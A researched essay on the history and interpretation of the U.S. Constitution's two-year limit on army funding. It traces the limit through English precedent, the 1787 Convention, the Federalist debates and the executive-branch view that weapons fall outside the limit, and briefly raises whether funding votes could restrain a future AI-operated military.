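# The two-year limit on army funding, and whether it could check an AI-operated force

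## What does the two-year clause say, and where did it come from?

The two-year clause, in Article I, Section 8, Clause 12 of the United States Constitution, limits how far ahead Congress may fund an army. It gives Congress the power to "raise and support Armies, but no Appropriation of Money to that Use shall ..." Lawyers also call it the Army Clause or the Armies Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* (2024) traces it to two conflicting concerns in the 1780s. Americans distrusted professional soldiers in peacetime, but they also wanted a force that could protect the new country.

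The clause only bars Congress from funding an army more than two years ahead. Congress can keep an army of any size indefinitely, in peace as well as in war, if it keeps renewing the money. *The Armies Clause*, an essay in the conservative Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution, concludes that if Congress did nothing, the army would cease to exist for lack of funding.

Army funding expires unless Congress renews it, so either the House or the Senate can stop it by declining to act, and the president has nothing to veto. Most laws, by contrast, stay in force until Congress repeals them, and a president who supports a law can veto its repeal.

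The Constitution puts no such limit on any other kind of spending. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could give a consumer-finance regulator a standing source of income. The Court cited the two-year clause as part of its evidence, reasoning that the framers knew how to put a time limit on funding and did so only for armies. Consistent with that reasoning, the first Congress let customs officers and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from the revenue they collected, but it funded the War Department through a yearly law, which provided up to $137,000 in 1789.

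For most of its history, the clause has applied to armies of people, who need pay and food all year. Matthew Lawrence and Mark Nevitt, law professors at Emory University, argue in Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* that land forces are ceasing to depend on human soldiers, and that this is one reason to take the clause seriously again. An AI force, in which autonomous machines and AI models replace soldiers in the fighting and much of the support work, might need far less new money once a government has bought it. Whether a funding vote could restrain such a force depends on exactly what the vote controls.

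### What Congress decides when it votes money

A standing army is a professional land force that a government maintains in peace as well as war. According to the Heritage Foundation essay, soldiers in a standing army enlisted for long periods and made a career of it, while those in a temporary army often served for one conflict.

Two kinds of law stand behind such a force in the United States. An authorization creates or permits the force but supplies no money. An appropriation supplies it: the Supreme Court defines an appropriation as a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The two-year clause touches only the appropriation. Congress could write an army of half a million into permanent law, and that law would never expire. The soldiers would simply have no lawful pay once the money behind them ran out. (Lawyers dispute whether "support"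 takes in weapons as well as soldiers and their upkeep.)

An appropriation also has a period of availability, the time within which the army may commit the money. Payment often comes years later. The American government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Suppose Congress gives the army $10 million for trucks, available for the fiscal year that ends on 30 September 2027. In August 2027 the army signs a contract with a manufacturer for the full sum, which creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. The trucks arrive in March 2029 and the Treasury pays for them then, about eighteen months after the money stopped being available for new contracts. The payment is allowed because the army made the commitment in time. If the army had waited until October 2027 to sign, it could not have used the money.

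In arguments about the clause, the "term" of an appropriation usually means this period of availability. On that reading, a Congress that refuses to renew the money prevents new commitments but doesn't cancel existing ones, such as trucks already on order. Early Congresses seem to have kept tighter control. According to Lawrence and Nevitt's essay, the army could sign long contracts at that time, but Congress had to vote the funds to honour them every two years, so a supplier who signed for five years depended on later Congresses to pay.

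A lapse occurs when an appropriation expires before Congress has passed a new one, and it results in a government shutdown. Congress now usually funds the military one year at a time, which is stricter than the Constitution requires, so a lapse can come well before the two-year limit. The Defense Department went through two lapses and one stopgap law before it received its full-year funding for 2026, about $839.2 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). Modern officials treat a lapse as a breakdown, but Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026), in *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot*, argue that the framers intended armies to be always under threat of a shutdown and to continue only with the approval of both chambers.

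### The English quarrel over the king's soldiers

The practice of controlling armies through their funding came from England. Before the seventeenth century, English kings raised armies for a particular war and then disbanded them. The kings' ordinary income came largely from hereditary sources such as crown lands and court fines, and Parliament had little claim to direct its spending. Wars usually cost more than this income, so the king had to ask Parliament for taxes, and Parliament came to specify what the taxes were for. The Supreme Court traced the idea of an appropriation to these bargains.

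In the 1628 Petition of Right, Parliament protested against the companies of soldiers and sailors that Charles I had dispersed across the country. Civil war followed, and Parliament learned that an army raised against a king could be dangerous too. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Army Clause*, Oliver Cromwell used the army to abolish Parliament and rule as a dictator. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown kept troops in peacetime. James II, a Roman Catholic, placed garrisons and camps around England, including one alarmingly near London. His Protestant subjects suspected him of building a Catholic army in Ireland.

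After James lost his throne in the revolution of 1688, Parliament wrote its complaints against him into the *Bill of Rights*. The statute received royal assent in December 1689, though official collections list it under 1688 because of how Parliament then dated its sessions. Its charges against James include keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and it declares any such army "against Law". Another article outlaws raising money for the Crown "for longer time" than Parliament has granted. The two articles gave Parliament a say over both the army and the taxes that paid for it, but neither set a fixed time limit, so Parliament could have consented to an army permanently.

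Parliament chose to renew its permission for the army every year, through a statute called the Mutiny Act. The jurist William Blackstone, in the *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, described the peacetime troops as disbanded automatically at the end of each year "unless continued by Parliament". Parliament also stripped the Crown of its remaining hereditary income and began to grant some taxes for a term of years, where earlier parliaments had granted them for the king's life. But the king's household and the civil government got their revenue for life. The American Constitution later made a similar distinction between funding for soldiers and funding for clerks and judges. The House of Commons still approves a maximum number of service men and women each year, in a paper that UK Parliament's *Ministry of Defence Votes A* describes as separate from the defence budget. The Ministry of Defence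 has asked for its current numbers only until 31 March 2027.

Americans inherited the English fear of standing armies and added grievances of their own. Britain kept troops in the colonies after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, and taxed the colonists to support them. In 1770 British soldiers shot into a crowd in Boston and killed several people. The Declaration of Independence complained in 1776 that the king had kept armies in America in peacetime without the consent of the colonial legislatures.

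After independence, however, Americans saw the risks of a weak national army. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could decide how many soldiers it needed but had to ask the states to supply them. After the war, Congress let the national army shrink to eighty men and a few officers. When an uprising known as Shays's Rebellion broke out in Massachusetts in 1786, the national government could not protect its own arsenal at Springfield. Many of the men who met in Philadelphia the next year to write a new constitution had fought in the war, and they wanted a Congress that could raise troops by itself.

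### Eighteen days in Philadelphia

James Madison, a delegate from Virginia, kept notes of the debates, which show the clause taking shape between 18 August and 5 September 1787. The draft let Congress "raise armies" and set no limits. On 18 August the delegates added "and support" without recorded debate, as Teaching American History's *Saturday, August 18* shows.

Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected at once that nothing in the draft checked a standing army in peacetime. He said the existing Congress was too weak to maintain one by itself, but the new one would not be. He and Luther Martin of Maryland moved to have the Constitution cap the number of peacetime troops, and Gerry had two or three thousand in mind. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina asked whether the country was to raise no troops until somebody attacked it, and Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey pointed out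 that countries generally prepare for war in peacetime. John Langdon of New Hampshire saw no reason to distrust the people's representatives so much. The Convention rejected the cap without dissent, even though it had two sponsors, because the Convention voted by state and neither man seems to have carried his own delegation.

The limit on army money came from a suggestion by Hugh Williamson of North Carolina. He reminded Gerry of a motion by George Mason of Virginia to limit the appropriation of revenue, and called it "the best guard in this case". Earlier that day, Mason had warned that a perpetual revenue must destroy the liberty of any country. He had praised British caution on the point and persuaded the Convention to ask a committee for a clause against it. Mason was talking about taxes in general and how many years a tax law should run, but Williamson saw that the same kind of limit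 would restrain an army. The Convention eventually kept the limit on army money after dropping the general limit on taxes.

Two days later another South Carolinian, Charles Pinckney (not the general), proposed wording close to the final clause. His proposal, in The Founders' Constitution's *Records of the Federal Convention*, would have barred grants of money for "military Land forces, for more than one year at a time". It also would have barred the country from keeping troops in peacetime without the legislature's consent, which is nearly the same as the English article of 1689. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024) connects the one-year limit with Parliament's annual funding bills for the British army. The Convention sent the proposal to a committee without discussing it.

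On 5 September a different committee, which handled postponed and unsettled questions, proposed the wording that now stands in the Constitution, extending the limit on army funding from one year to two. The same report contained the general rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law.

Madison records in *Wednesday, September 5* that Gerry objected again, saying he could see no reason to allow two years instead of one. Gerry said the clause implied that there was to be a standing army, which he thought dangerous to liberty and unnecessary even for so large a country, and that "the people would not bear it." If the country had to have a standing army, he wanted limits on its size and duration.

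Roger Sherman of Connecticut answered him that two years was the longest term the clause permitted, and that Congress could vote money for less. He opposed requiring a yearly vote because voters would elect the legislature every two years, and there might be no session in time to renew the money. Congress now sits for much of every year, but nobody expected that in 1787, and a strict one-year limit could have left the army without funds while Congress was out of session.

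The two-year limit matches the election cycle less closely than it seems to. A House in its last weeks could fund the army for two years, which would cover almost the whole term of the next House. The new members would get their say only near the end of that term, unless Congress kept to shorter grants, as it mostly has.

Sherman added that he would like "a reasonable restriction on the number and continuance" of a peacetime army. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as describing the clause under debate. Madison's notes read more naturally as a wish for a further restriction, since the clause doesn't limit the army's size. On that reading, Sherman shared much of Gerry's worry even as he answered him. The delegates then accepted the clause without dissent.

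Gerry had now failed to win either a cap on the army's size or a one-year limit on its funding. Near the end of the Convention, Mason tried to add a short warning about standing armies in peacetime. Madison supported him, arguing that it would not stop Congress from keeping an army if it found one necessary. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected that it would put a dishonourable mark on the military class, and the motion failed. Gerry, Mason and one other delegate who stayed to the end refused to sign the Constitution, and all three complained about the missing checks on standing armies.

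During the ratification campaign, opponents attacked the two-year limit by saying that even Britain funded its army only one year at a time. Madison replied in *Federalist, no. 41*, one of the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in defence of the Constitution, that Parliament kept to a single year only out of habit. No British law stopped it from funding the army for ten years. The American limit was longer, but Congress could not remove it by a vote.

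### Why the navy has no time limit

The Constitution gives Congress a separate power over the navy and sets no time limit on its funding. The Convention's notes record no reason for the difference. On 18 August the delegates replaced "to build and equip fleets" with "to provide and maintain a Navy", and the only recorded reason is that the new phrase was a more convenient definition of the power. No delegate is recorded as asking that day for a cap on ships or a limit on their funding, and Charles Pinckney's proposal two days later covered only land forces.

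Madison gave a reason in the same Federalist essay, published on 19 January 1788, four months after the Convention closed and during the fight over ratification. He argued that America's position resembled Britain's. An ocean separated it from the great powers, so a united America could find much of its security at sea, and the guns best able to keep foreign enemies away "can never be turned by a perfidious government against our liberties". Madison did not explain why, but a warship cannot garrison an inland town, search a house or march into a legislature, as soldiers can. People in England and Boston had seen soldiers do some of these things.

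Madison's "never" was too strong, even on his own evidence. A few lines later he warned people on the coast that raiders might force their towns to pay a ransom to escape burning, and he described New York's great port as almost a hostage to foreign enemies. American warships could have done the same damage. His argument holds up better as a claim about control, because a fleet can wreck a harbour but cannot govern the country behind it without putting men ashore.

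## How was a vote every two years supposed to make a standing army safe?

An army, unlike a fleet, could govern a country from its towns, so supporters of the Constitution had to explain why a national army would not do so. Alexander Hamilton, a New York lawyer who had sat in the Convention, gave the fullest explanation in three newspaper essays published between 19 and 22 December 1787. Critics objected that the Constitution let Congress keep an army in peacetime. Hamilton answered that Congress needed this power, and that a time limit on army funding would protect the country better than a ban on peacetime armies.

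### A deadline instead of a ban

The constitutions of Pennsylvania and North Carolina already said that the state "ought not" to keep up standing armies in peacetime. In *The Federalist 25*, Hamilton asked how such a rule would work. If it covered only keeping up an army, and not raising one, somebody would have to decide whether the army became unlawful after a week, a month or a year. The government itself would also judge whether the danger had passed. If the rule covered raising troops too, the country couldn't start recruiting until it was invaded.

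Hamilton's current example was Pennsylvania, which had decided to raise troops in peacetime because of disorder in one or two counties, despite its own declaration against doing so. He concluded that governments ignore restrictions that run against their needs, and that each breach makes the next one easier. He also cited Sparta, which did not let anyone serve as admiral twice. When Sparta's allies wanted the commander Lysander back, the Spartans gave him an admiral's power and called him vice-admiral.

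The two-year clause is much easier to obey than a ban on standing armies. A Congress that faces a real danger can vote the money again, so it has little reason to cheat. This is a good argument for preferring a deadline to a ban, but it also means the deadline alone doesn't prevent a standing army. Hamilton still had to show why Congress would ever let the money end, and why the army would then disband.

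### The argument in five premises

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 24*, called the clause "a great and real security" against keeping troops without an evident need. He gave most of his reasons three days later in *The Federalist 26*. They come down to five premises:

1. Congress must vote in public. At least once every two years it has to debate whether to keep an army and take a formal vote that its constituents can see.
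2. Congress cannot give the executive permanent funds for an army, even if it wishes to. The limit binds a trusting Congress as much as a suspicious one.
3. Somebody will raise the alarm. The party out of power will attack the majority whenever the army's money comes up, and the state legislatures will be watching for any abuse by the national government.
4. An army large enough to threaten the country's liberty can grow only slowly and in plain sight. It would need several increases, spread over several elections.
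5. An army cannot live without supplies, so it must disband when the money ends.

Hamilton mostly assumed the fifth premise, that an army cannot survive without the money. Joseph Story, then a Supreme Court justice, stated it outright in his *Commentaries on the Constitution* in 1833, writing that unless the people's representatives voted supplies every two years, "the whole establishment must fall". The other premises depend on this one, because a public refusal to pay threatens an army only if it needs the money.

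The public vote and the bar on permanent funds are legal rules. Lawrence and colleagues point out that Justice Clarence Thomas quoted Hamilton's account of both in the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion on consumer-finance funding. The alarm, the slow growth and the need for supplies are predictions about how politicians and armies behave, and they could turn out wrong even if everybody obeyed the Constitution.

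Hamilton put most of his effort into arguing that a dangerous army would grow slowly. If it took six years to build, Congress would have to vote money for it at least three times. Every House seat would come up for election three times in those years, and every Senate seat once. The plotters would need to win over enough of the newcomers after each election, and a single honest member could expose them. Hamilton asked whether anyone could believe that every man would turn traitor to his constituents the instant he took his seat. He also thought the army's size would give the plot away, because a country at peace and far from its enemies would have no believable reason for so many soldiers.

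Madison, in *The Federalist 41*, relied even more on the country's geographic position. He ranked the time limit as the second-best precaution against standing armies. The best was the Union itself, because a united America, separated from the great powers by an ocean, would have no excuse for a large army. Both men therefore expected Congress to use the vote to supervise a small peacetime force, and expected any large one to look suspicious.

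### Who can stop the money

The expiry of army money weakens a president who wants to keep an army that most of Congress opposes. If the funding were permanent, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to end it over a veto. At full attendance today, that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. The president could therefore keep the army with the support of just 34 senators, even if every representative voted to end the funding.

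If the funds expire instead, opponents can defeat a renewal with 218 representatives or 51 senators, or with 50 senators if the vice president doesn't break the tie in favour of the money. Under the Senate's present rules, 41 senators can also block most bills by refusing to let debate end (a filibuster), because ending it takes 60 votes. A president who could have kept the funding with the support of 34 senators now needs 218 representatives and usually 60 senators.

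Hamilton's argument doesn't depend on the filibuster, which is a Senate rule. Without it, a simple majority in either chamber can still refuse the money.

In the 2024 consumer-finance case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an argument by lenders' trade associations that each chamber must have the same power over every agency's funding.

Fewer votes can decide the matter when members stay away. An anonymous New York critic writing as Brutus complained in *Brutus, no. 9* that raising an army under the new plan would take only the president, seven senators and fewer representatives than two states would send. He seems to have assumed the lowest legal attendance. The first House was to have 65 members, so 33 could do business and 17 could carry a vote, one fewer than Virginia and Massachusetts would have together. Under the existing system, nine of the thirteen states had to agree before Congress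 could ask for troops, and the state legislatures then had to supply them. Brutus offered to drop his whole objection to standing armies if the new Congress faced the same restriction.

### Would Congress ever refuse?

The critics doubted that anybody who could refuse the money would do so. Another anonymous writer, the Federal Farmer, made this point in *Federal Farmer, no. 3*, dated 10 October 1787, ten weeks before Hamilton's essays. He expected that Congress would readily pay for an army once it existed, because too many people would want to keep it. Many of the men likely to run the new government were fond of standing armies, he wrote, and many families would see the army as an agreeable career for their sons.

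He also noticed that the two-year limit does not apply to enlistments, so Congress could sign up soldiers for any number of years. If it enlisted ten thousand men for six years, the next Congress would be legally free to stop paying them, but it would have to break a promise to ten thousand armed men with four years left to serve. The Federal Farmer remarked, without explaining what he meant, that if Congress did let the money run out, the army would "be left to take care of itself".

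Story pointed out that Congress may disband an army at any time, or fund it for less than two years. That answers the legal worry about long enlistments, although a president could veto a law disbanding the army but not the expiry of its funding. It doesn't show that Congress would want to refuse funding.

Hamilton relied on political rivalry to make the vote a safeguard. He expected a party out of power to look for ways to attack the majority, and he thought the army would always be "a favourable topic for declamation". Thomas Dawes, a delegate to the Massachusetts ratifying convention, relied on elections. According to the history blog Last Best Hope of Earth, in *Constitution Sunday* (2021), Dawes told the convention that newly elected representatives would decide on the renewal. Members of the English legislature served for seven years, which he thought was long enough to form dangerous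 ties with the army's leaders. Dawes overlooked the possibility that an outgoing House would vote the money before the new representatives took office.

Hamilton also expected the state legislatures to raise the alarm, and he thought they could be the "arm" of the people's discontent as well as its voice. Brutus replied in *Brutus 10* that a state legislature has no lawful way to stop Congress from passing or enforcing a law that the Constitution allows. It could only stir people up to resist, and he thought such resistance destroyed governments more often than it corrected them. This is a fair objection to the states serving as an "arm", but a weaker one to the prediction that they would warn people, since a warning needs no legal power.

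In 1833, Story reported that Congress had voted army money one year at a time ever since the Constitution took effect, and he treated this as proof that the critics had worried about nothing. But he also wrote that the subject now "attracts no notice" and would hardly make a topic even for popular speeches. Forty-five years after ratification, Congress still voted on the money regularly, but the votes no longer drew the public attention that Hamilton had predicted.

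Perhaps a small army had given nobody cause to complain, which is roughly how Story saw it. The record fits the Federal Farmer's prediction equally well, because a Congress that always renewed the money would also hold regular votes with little debate. Only a Congress that wanted to end an army, or at least stop one from growing, would test Hamilton's claim.

### One year or two

The Federal Farmer wanted a limit shorter than two years. In *Federal Farmer, no. 18*, dated 25 January 1788, he proposed that Congress should have to pass an act every year to keep up land forces, and that no grant of money for them should last longer than a year. He suggested requiring a special majority for those acts. He also described a stricter plan, under which Congress could raise perhaps 2,000 troops by itself in peacetime and 12,000 in war, and would have to ask the states for any more.

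He supported the yearly vote by pointing to British practice. Madison replied that Parliament kept to one year only out of habit. This corrects the comparison with Britain but does not show that two years are better than one.

Madison also argued that Americans could trust Congress to fund the army for two years at a time, because voters chose the House every second year and even the British House of Commons had never wished or dared to fund its army for longer than one. Members of the Commons sat for seven years, a small part of the people elected many of them, and the Crown corrupted them. But if political pressure alone could hold a corrupt Parliament to one year, a written limit would add very little. The limit matters when that pressure fails and a legislature is ready to give the executive whatever it asks for. Parliament had done almost exactly that for James II in 1685.

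Story gave a better reason for allowing the second year, which was that a war or a public calamity might prevent Congress from meeting annually. Roger Sherman had given a similar reason at the Convention. In practice, Congress voted on army funding every year, as the Federal Farmer had wanted, but it did so out of the same kind of habit that Madison had described in Britain.

### An army that turns on its government

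Hamilton mainly discussed rulers who might misuse an army. Brutus saw an equal or perhaps greater danger in rulers losing control of it. He recalled that the Roman republic had lawfully appointed Julius Caesar to his command and Caesar then used his soldiers to overthrow it. His other example was Oliver Cromwell's army in England.

The English case is a particular problem for the theory that a legislature can control an army by controlling its money, because Parliament controlled the funding of the army that turned on it. *Brutus 8* quotes a speech by the British politician Pulteney, who reminded the House of Commons that it had raised that army, paid it and appointed its generals. He warned that if Parliament ever displeased a favourite general, "the army will dismiss the parliament".

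Brutus thought the United States had come close to the same thing. At the end of the Revolutionary War, an anonymous writer urged the army's officers to keep their weapons until they received justice. Their main grievance was that Congress had fallen far behind on their pay. Brutus believed that the army would have refused to disband if George Washington and a few other senior officers had supported the idea. The episode complicates the premise about supplies, that soldiers without pay go home, because they may instead stay together and demand it. The army did disband, but Brutus credited Washington's character and asked whether the country could expect to be so lucky every time.

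Brutus proposed a limited ban on troops and a higher voting threshold for raising them. He accepted Hamilton's points that a total ban would be foolish and that a ban only on keeping troops up would be too weak. His plan allowed troops for arsenals and necessary frontier posts, and let Congress raise an army when a foreign power threatened to attack. Raising any troops in peacetime would require a vote of two thirds of the members of both houses. In today's Congress, if each house voted separately, 34 senators could block a peacetime army. Hamilton's question about who judges the danger still applies, since Congress would decide whether an attack threatened. But a small majority could no longer raise a peacetime army.

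Several state conventions asked for some form of two-thirds rule, but none became law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fear of standing armies instead shaped the Second Amendment, on the militia and the right to bear arms, and the Third Amendment, against quartering soldiers in private homes.

Story called the danger imaginary because only the people's representatives could raise an army. That misses Brutus's argument, since the armies he described had turned on the bodies that authorized them. Hamilton's premise that an army would grow slowly is a better reply, because a few thousand men on a distant frontier could hardly seize a continent. Madison also argued, as the Congressional Research Service notes, that the state governments could repel a national army if they had the people on their side. This may well have been true in 1788, but it depends on other armed men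 and would matter only after control of the money had failed.

### An army that pays for itself

Hamilton himself reported the most serious objection in his essay. Unnamed critics had argued that the two-year limit would be useless against a president who already commanded a force large enough to frighten the people into submission. In Hamilton's words, such a president "would find resources in that very force" and could do without money from Congress.

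Under the critics' mechanism, soldiers could seize food and horses and help tax collectors take money by force. Madison expected import duties to be a principal source of federal revenue for a considerable time, so troops who held the customs houses in a few large ports would have controlled much of the government's income. The president could then have collected the money even if Congress had refused it by a wide margin.

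This objection shows that the premise about supplies contains two claims. One is that an army needs supplies, and the other is that it can get them only from Congress. The whole argument depends on the second. Story replied to a similar objection by asking how a president could keep an army that Congress would not fund. "The army cannot go without supplies," he wrote, and he thought it absolutely impossible for a president to maintain one against the will of the nation. But the critics agreed that an army needs supplies and denied only that Congress was the sole source of them, and Story gave no reason to think it was.

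Hamilton was more careful. He asked what excuse could put a president in command of so large a force in peacetime. If a rebellion or foreign war had made the force necessary, he said, the objection did not apply, because it concerned peacetime armies. But he admitted that defending the country might someday require an army big enough to endanger its liberty. He wrote that there was "neither preventative nor cure" for that calamity, and that no form of government could guard against it. He thought it altogether unlikely in a united country that could also call on its militia, and far more likely if the states broke apart and armed against one another.

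Hamilton never denied that a large enough army could feed and pay itself. He argued only that a president would not get one in peacetime. His argument implies that the two-year vote can stop an army from becoming too strong, but cannot reliably disband one that already is. Congress has to refuse the money while the army still depends on it. Nobody in the debate said how large an army could grow before it no longer did, and Congress could easily act too late.

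Hamilton's question about the excuse is weak because he had answered it himself the day before. In *The Federalist 25*, he imagined a president and Congress plotting together and observed how easily they could "fabricate pretences of approaching danger". He wrote that hostilities with Native American nations would always be at hand, or the plotters could provoke a foreign power and then calm it with concessions. Once the army existed, they could use it for their scheme, whatever the original reason for raising it. Brutus agreed that nobody would lack plausible reasons to raise an army.

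The two essays don't flatly contradict each other. Hamilton argued in the earlier one that conspirators could get around a ban on peacetime armies. In the later one he added that the two-year clause would force them to repeat their story at every renewal, before new members and a hostile opposition, so a false alarm that worked once might not work a third time. That advantage survives the objection, but it depends on people being able to recognize a false alarm, and the earlier essay gives little reason to expect that they would.

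Real wars are a larger problem for this safeguard because an army raised for a war still exists on the first day of peace, with its weapons, its officers and perhaps a popular general. Hamilton set this case aside because the objection concerned peacetime, but the officers Brutus worried about belonged to a wartime army that was waiting to go home. A vote to end funding might well succeed then, because most armies do obey. Hamilton had already said that there was no cure if the army chose not to obey.

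The reply also assumes that a large peacetime army would be unusual enough to alarm people. That was reasonable in 1787, when the national army had recently shrunk to almost nothing. It is much less reasonable in a country that has kept a large force for decades and regards it as normal. The public vote would still take place there, but the army's size would no longer give voters the warning Hamilton expected, and an opposition party would have to persuade them that something else had changed.

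### James II and the army that needed no vote

In the same essay, Hamilton gave a historical example of an army that did not depend on a regular vote, though he used it for another purpose. He wrote that Charles II kept about 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and that James II increased the number to 30,000 and paid them "out of his civil list". A civil list usually means the money for a monarch's household and civil government, but in James's time a single royal revenue paid for the court, the navy and the army.

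James owed most of this revenue to Parliament. According to British History Online's *Introduction* to the treasury records of his reign, the House of Commons voted without dissent on 22 May 1685, within minutes of hearing him speak, to give him for life the revenue that his late brother, Charles, had held. Nobody asked for an estimate of what the government cost. Parliament soon added further duties for terms of five to eight years, and none of these acts tied the money to a particular use. James ended up with nearly £2 million a year, compared with the £1.2 million an earlier Parliament had promised Charles.

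In that speech, James anticipated that some members might prefer to give him money from time to time so that he would have to call Parliament often. He told them that this "would be a very improper method to take with me".

When James returned in November to ask for more money, he said the cost of the army had more than doubled. The Commons were ready to grant £700,000 but avoided naming the army as its purpose, because they did not want to seem to approve of a standing force. Then the House of Lords began to attack his employment of Catholic officers. He suspended Parliament on 20 November, giving up the £700,000, and that Parliament never sat again. He kept his army for three more years. In the year from Easter 1687 it cost about £547,000, roughly a quarter of the £2.2 million the Exchequer received, including loans.

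This history supports Hamilton's second premise better than anything in his essay. James could ignore Parliament because it had given him an income for life, and the two-year clause bars Congress from making the same mistake with an army. A president who ignored the critics in Congress would run out of lawful army money within two years.

But James had other resources that a rule about appropriations would not have removed. His brother's lifetime grant ended when Charles died in February 1685. For the next three and a half months James collected customs and excise duties with, in theory, no legal right to them, and the merchants did not resist. He also accepted a gift worth about £40,000 from Louis XIV of France and asked for much more. According to British History Online, his ministers told the French ambassador that if Parliament tried to grant the customs for only a year or another fixed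 term, James was prepared to break with Parliament and keep the revenue by force. The two-year clause did not yet exist, but James had seriously considered the conduct that Hamilton's unnamed critics later feared.

The army also gave James a way to influence the voters who were supposed to restrain him. The National Army Museum's *The 'Glorious Revolution'* describes how he stationed three troops of cavalry in Gloucester in October 1686 and enrolled the men as town voters to help elect a Catholic mayor. Hamilton expected regular elections to expose any plot before the army grew too strong, but he did not consider that soldiers might take part in them.

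James lost his army because the people in it would not fight for him, even though he still had his revenue. William of Orange, the Dutch ruler and James's son-in-law, landed in Devon on 5 November 1688 with about 14,000 men. James had twice as many soldiers on Salisbury Plain, but some of his officers had already joined William, and he no longer trusted the rest. He ordered a retreat on 23 November. His ablest commander, John Churchill, deserted that night, and many more officers and men followed. According to the National Army Museum, only 4,000 of the 30,000 men James had ordered to Salisbury remained by 10 December. Parliament had not met for three years and had not cut off the army's pay.

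## Does the limit cover weapons, or only soldiers and their upkeep?

Hamilton assumed that an army could not survive without supplies from Congress, but the two-year clause refers only to money used to "raise and support Armies". Lawyers have disagreed about whether that support includes weapons. Since 1904 the executive branch has held that it does not, which would let Congress fund guns and aircraft for as long as it likes. Lawrence and Nevitt argue that this reading is a mistake. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

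### A royalty on guns

In 1904 the government was considering a contract to pay a royalty for a patent used in making guns and other equipment. According to Justia's *The Power to Raise and Maintain Armed Forces*, the payments were likely to continue for more than two years. The guns were for forts, and GAO (1973), the auditing agency of Congress, records that the money for arming forts had no expiry date. Solicitor General Henry Hoyt, one of the Justice Department's most senior lawyers, had to decide whether the two-year clause forbade the contract.

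Hoyt decided that the limit did not cover weapons. He thought the clause covered only the cost of raising an army and of supporting it "in the strict sense of the word". He saw guns and ammunition as among "the various means which an army may use in military operations", which make an army effective but do not raise or support it.

Hoyt drew much of his argument from other parts of the Constitution. Congress can declare war, so he thought it must also be able to prepare for one by building forts and storing weapons. It can tax for the common defence, and it governs the land it buys for forts, magazines and arsenals. None of these powers has a time limit. He reasoned that if the framers had wanted to restrict the purchase of weapons, they would have said so clearly rather than leave it to a doubtful inference from the word "support".

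Hoyt also argued that if the two-year limit covered weapons, Congress could not order any fort or cannon that took longer than two years to complete. The Constitution lets no money leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and he took this to forbid contracts that Congress had not yet funded.

This is the weakest part of Hoyt's opinion, because he ignores the difference between committing money and paying it. A time limit on an appropriation generally restricts only when the money can be committed, as GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004) confirms, so the army could have signed a contract for a cannon within two years and paid for it much later. Hoyt's difficulty arises only if the last payment must also fall within the two years.

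### From fort guns to aircraft

The next dispute came in 1941, over the Lend-Lease bill, which allowed the United States to sell or lease weapons to foreign governments. The bill set up a revolving fund, in which the proceeds of one deal could pay for making more weapons. If the two-year clause covered weapons, such a permanent fund would have plainly violated it.

The House committee in charge of the bill cited Hoyt and reported that neither the terms nor the spirit of the clause covered military equipment. It added that Congress had created many such funds during the First World War and had passed similar provisions twice in 1940. Republican members filed a minority report calling this interpretation unconstitutional. The Republicans then won a floor amendment that ended the relevant provisions after two years, according to Lawrence and Nevitt.

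Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In Just Security's *The Army Clause*, Scott Levy and Kevin McNellis write that Congress adopted Hoyt's reading in 1941, while Lawrence and Nevitt call the amendment a direct rebuke to him. Both claims seem too strong. A committee report is not a decision by Congress, and members could have wanted a two-year limit because they did not trust the president with so much power in peacetime. The amended law was compatible with either reading, though Hoyt's view clearly met resistance in Congress.

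In 1948 the new Air Force wanted to request aircraft money that would remain available until spent. Its general counsel saw no legal objection, and Attorney General Tom Clark agreed, relying on Hoyt and on Congress's practice. This extended to aircraft an exemption that began with guns for coastal forts. Those guns have some of the harmlessness that Madison saw in a navy, since they cannot travel inland to threaten a town, whereas bombers can.

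GAO's *Lack of Congressional Control over "Pipeline" Funding* (1973) was a reply to Congressman Charles Vanik, who was worried about the large sums the Defense Department could still commit from earlier years' appropriations. He asked which of those appropriations might break the two-year limit. GAO answered that it was not its place to question a law's constitutionality, and that it would give every appropriation full effect until the courts finally struck it down.

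GAO did, however, sort the accounts by how long their funding lasted. Congress was then funding military pay and operation and maintenance for one year, research for two and procurement for three, while construction money had no expiry date. Only procurement and construction could have broken the two-year limit, and under Hoyt's reading neither did. GAO called that reading "very strict", but said that it had apparently gone unchallenged and that GAO knew of no court decision applying the clause. It cited the 1941 committee reports but not the minority's objection.

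Clark, the House committee and GAO all relied on Hoyt. They gave his reading decades of official acceptance but added little to his argument, so the case for it still depends largely on his opinion. Lawrence and Nevitt say that opinion was three pages long and cited no founding-era dictionary or early statute.

### What did "support" mean in 1787?

Lawrence and Nevitt try to provide that missing evidence in *Reviving the Military's Term Limit*, forthcoming in the *George Washington Law Review*. They report that founding-era dictionaries defined "support" broadly, as to maintain, to aid or to "supply with what is wanted". On this definition, buying an army the muskets it needs counts as supporting it.

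Lawrence and Nevitt also point to the Articles of Confederation, which, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation essay, required each state to raise its share of the men and "clothe, arm, and equip them, in a soldierlike manner". They treat "raise and support" as a shorter way of saying the same thing.

Hoyt had explicitly denied that the two phrases were equivalent, and the comparison doesn't prove him wrong. The framers had a model that named weapons, but they left weapons out of their own wording. They also used the word "arming" a few lines later, in the clause on the militia. But if "support" leaves out weapons, the Constitution never expressly lets Congress arm its own soldiers. That would be a strange omission by men who had watched the old Congress struggle to supply its troops. Hoyt could avoid this problem only by finding the power to arm soldiers in the clauses on war and taxation.

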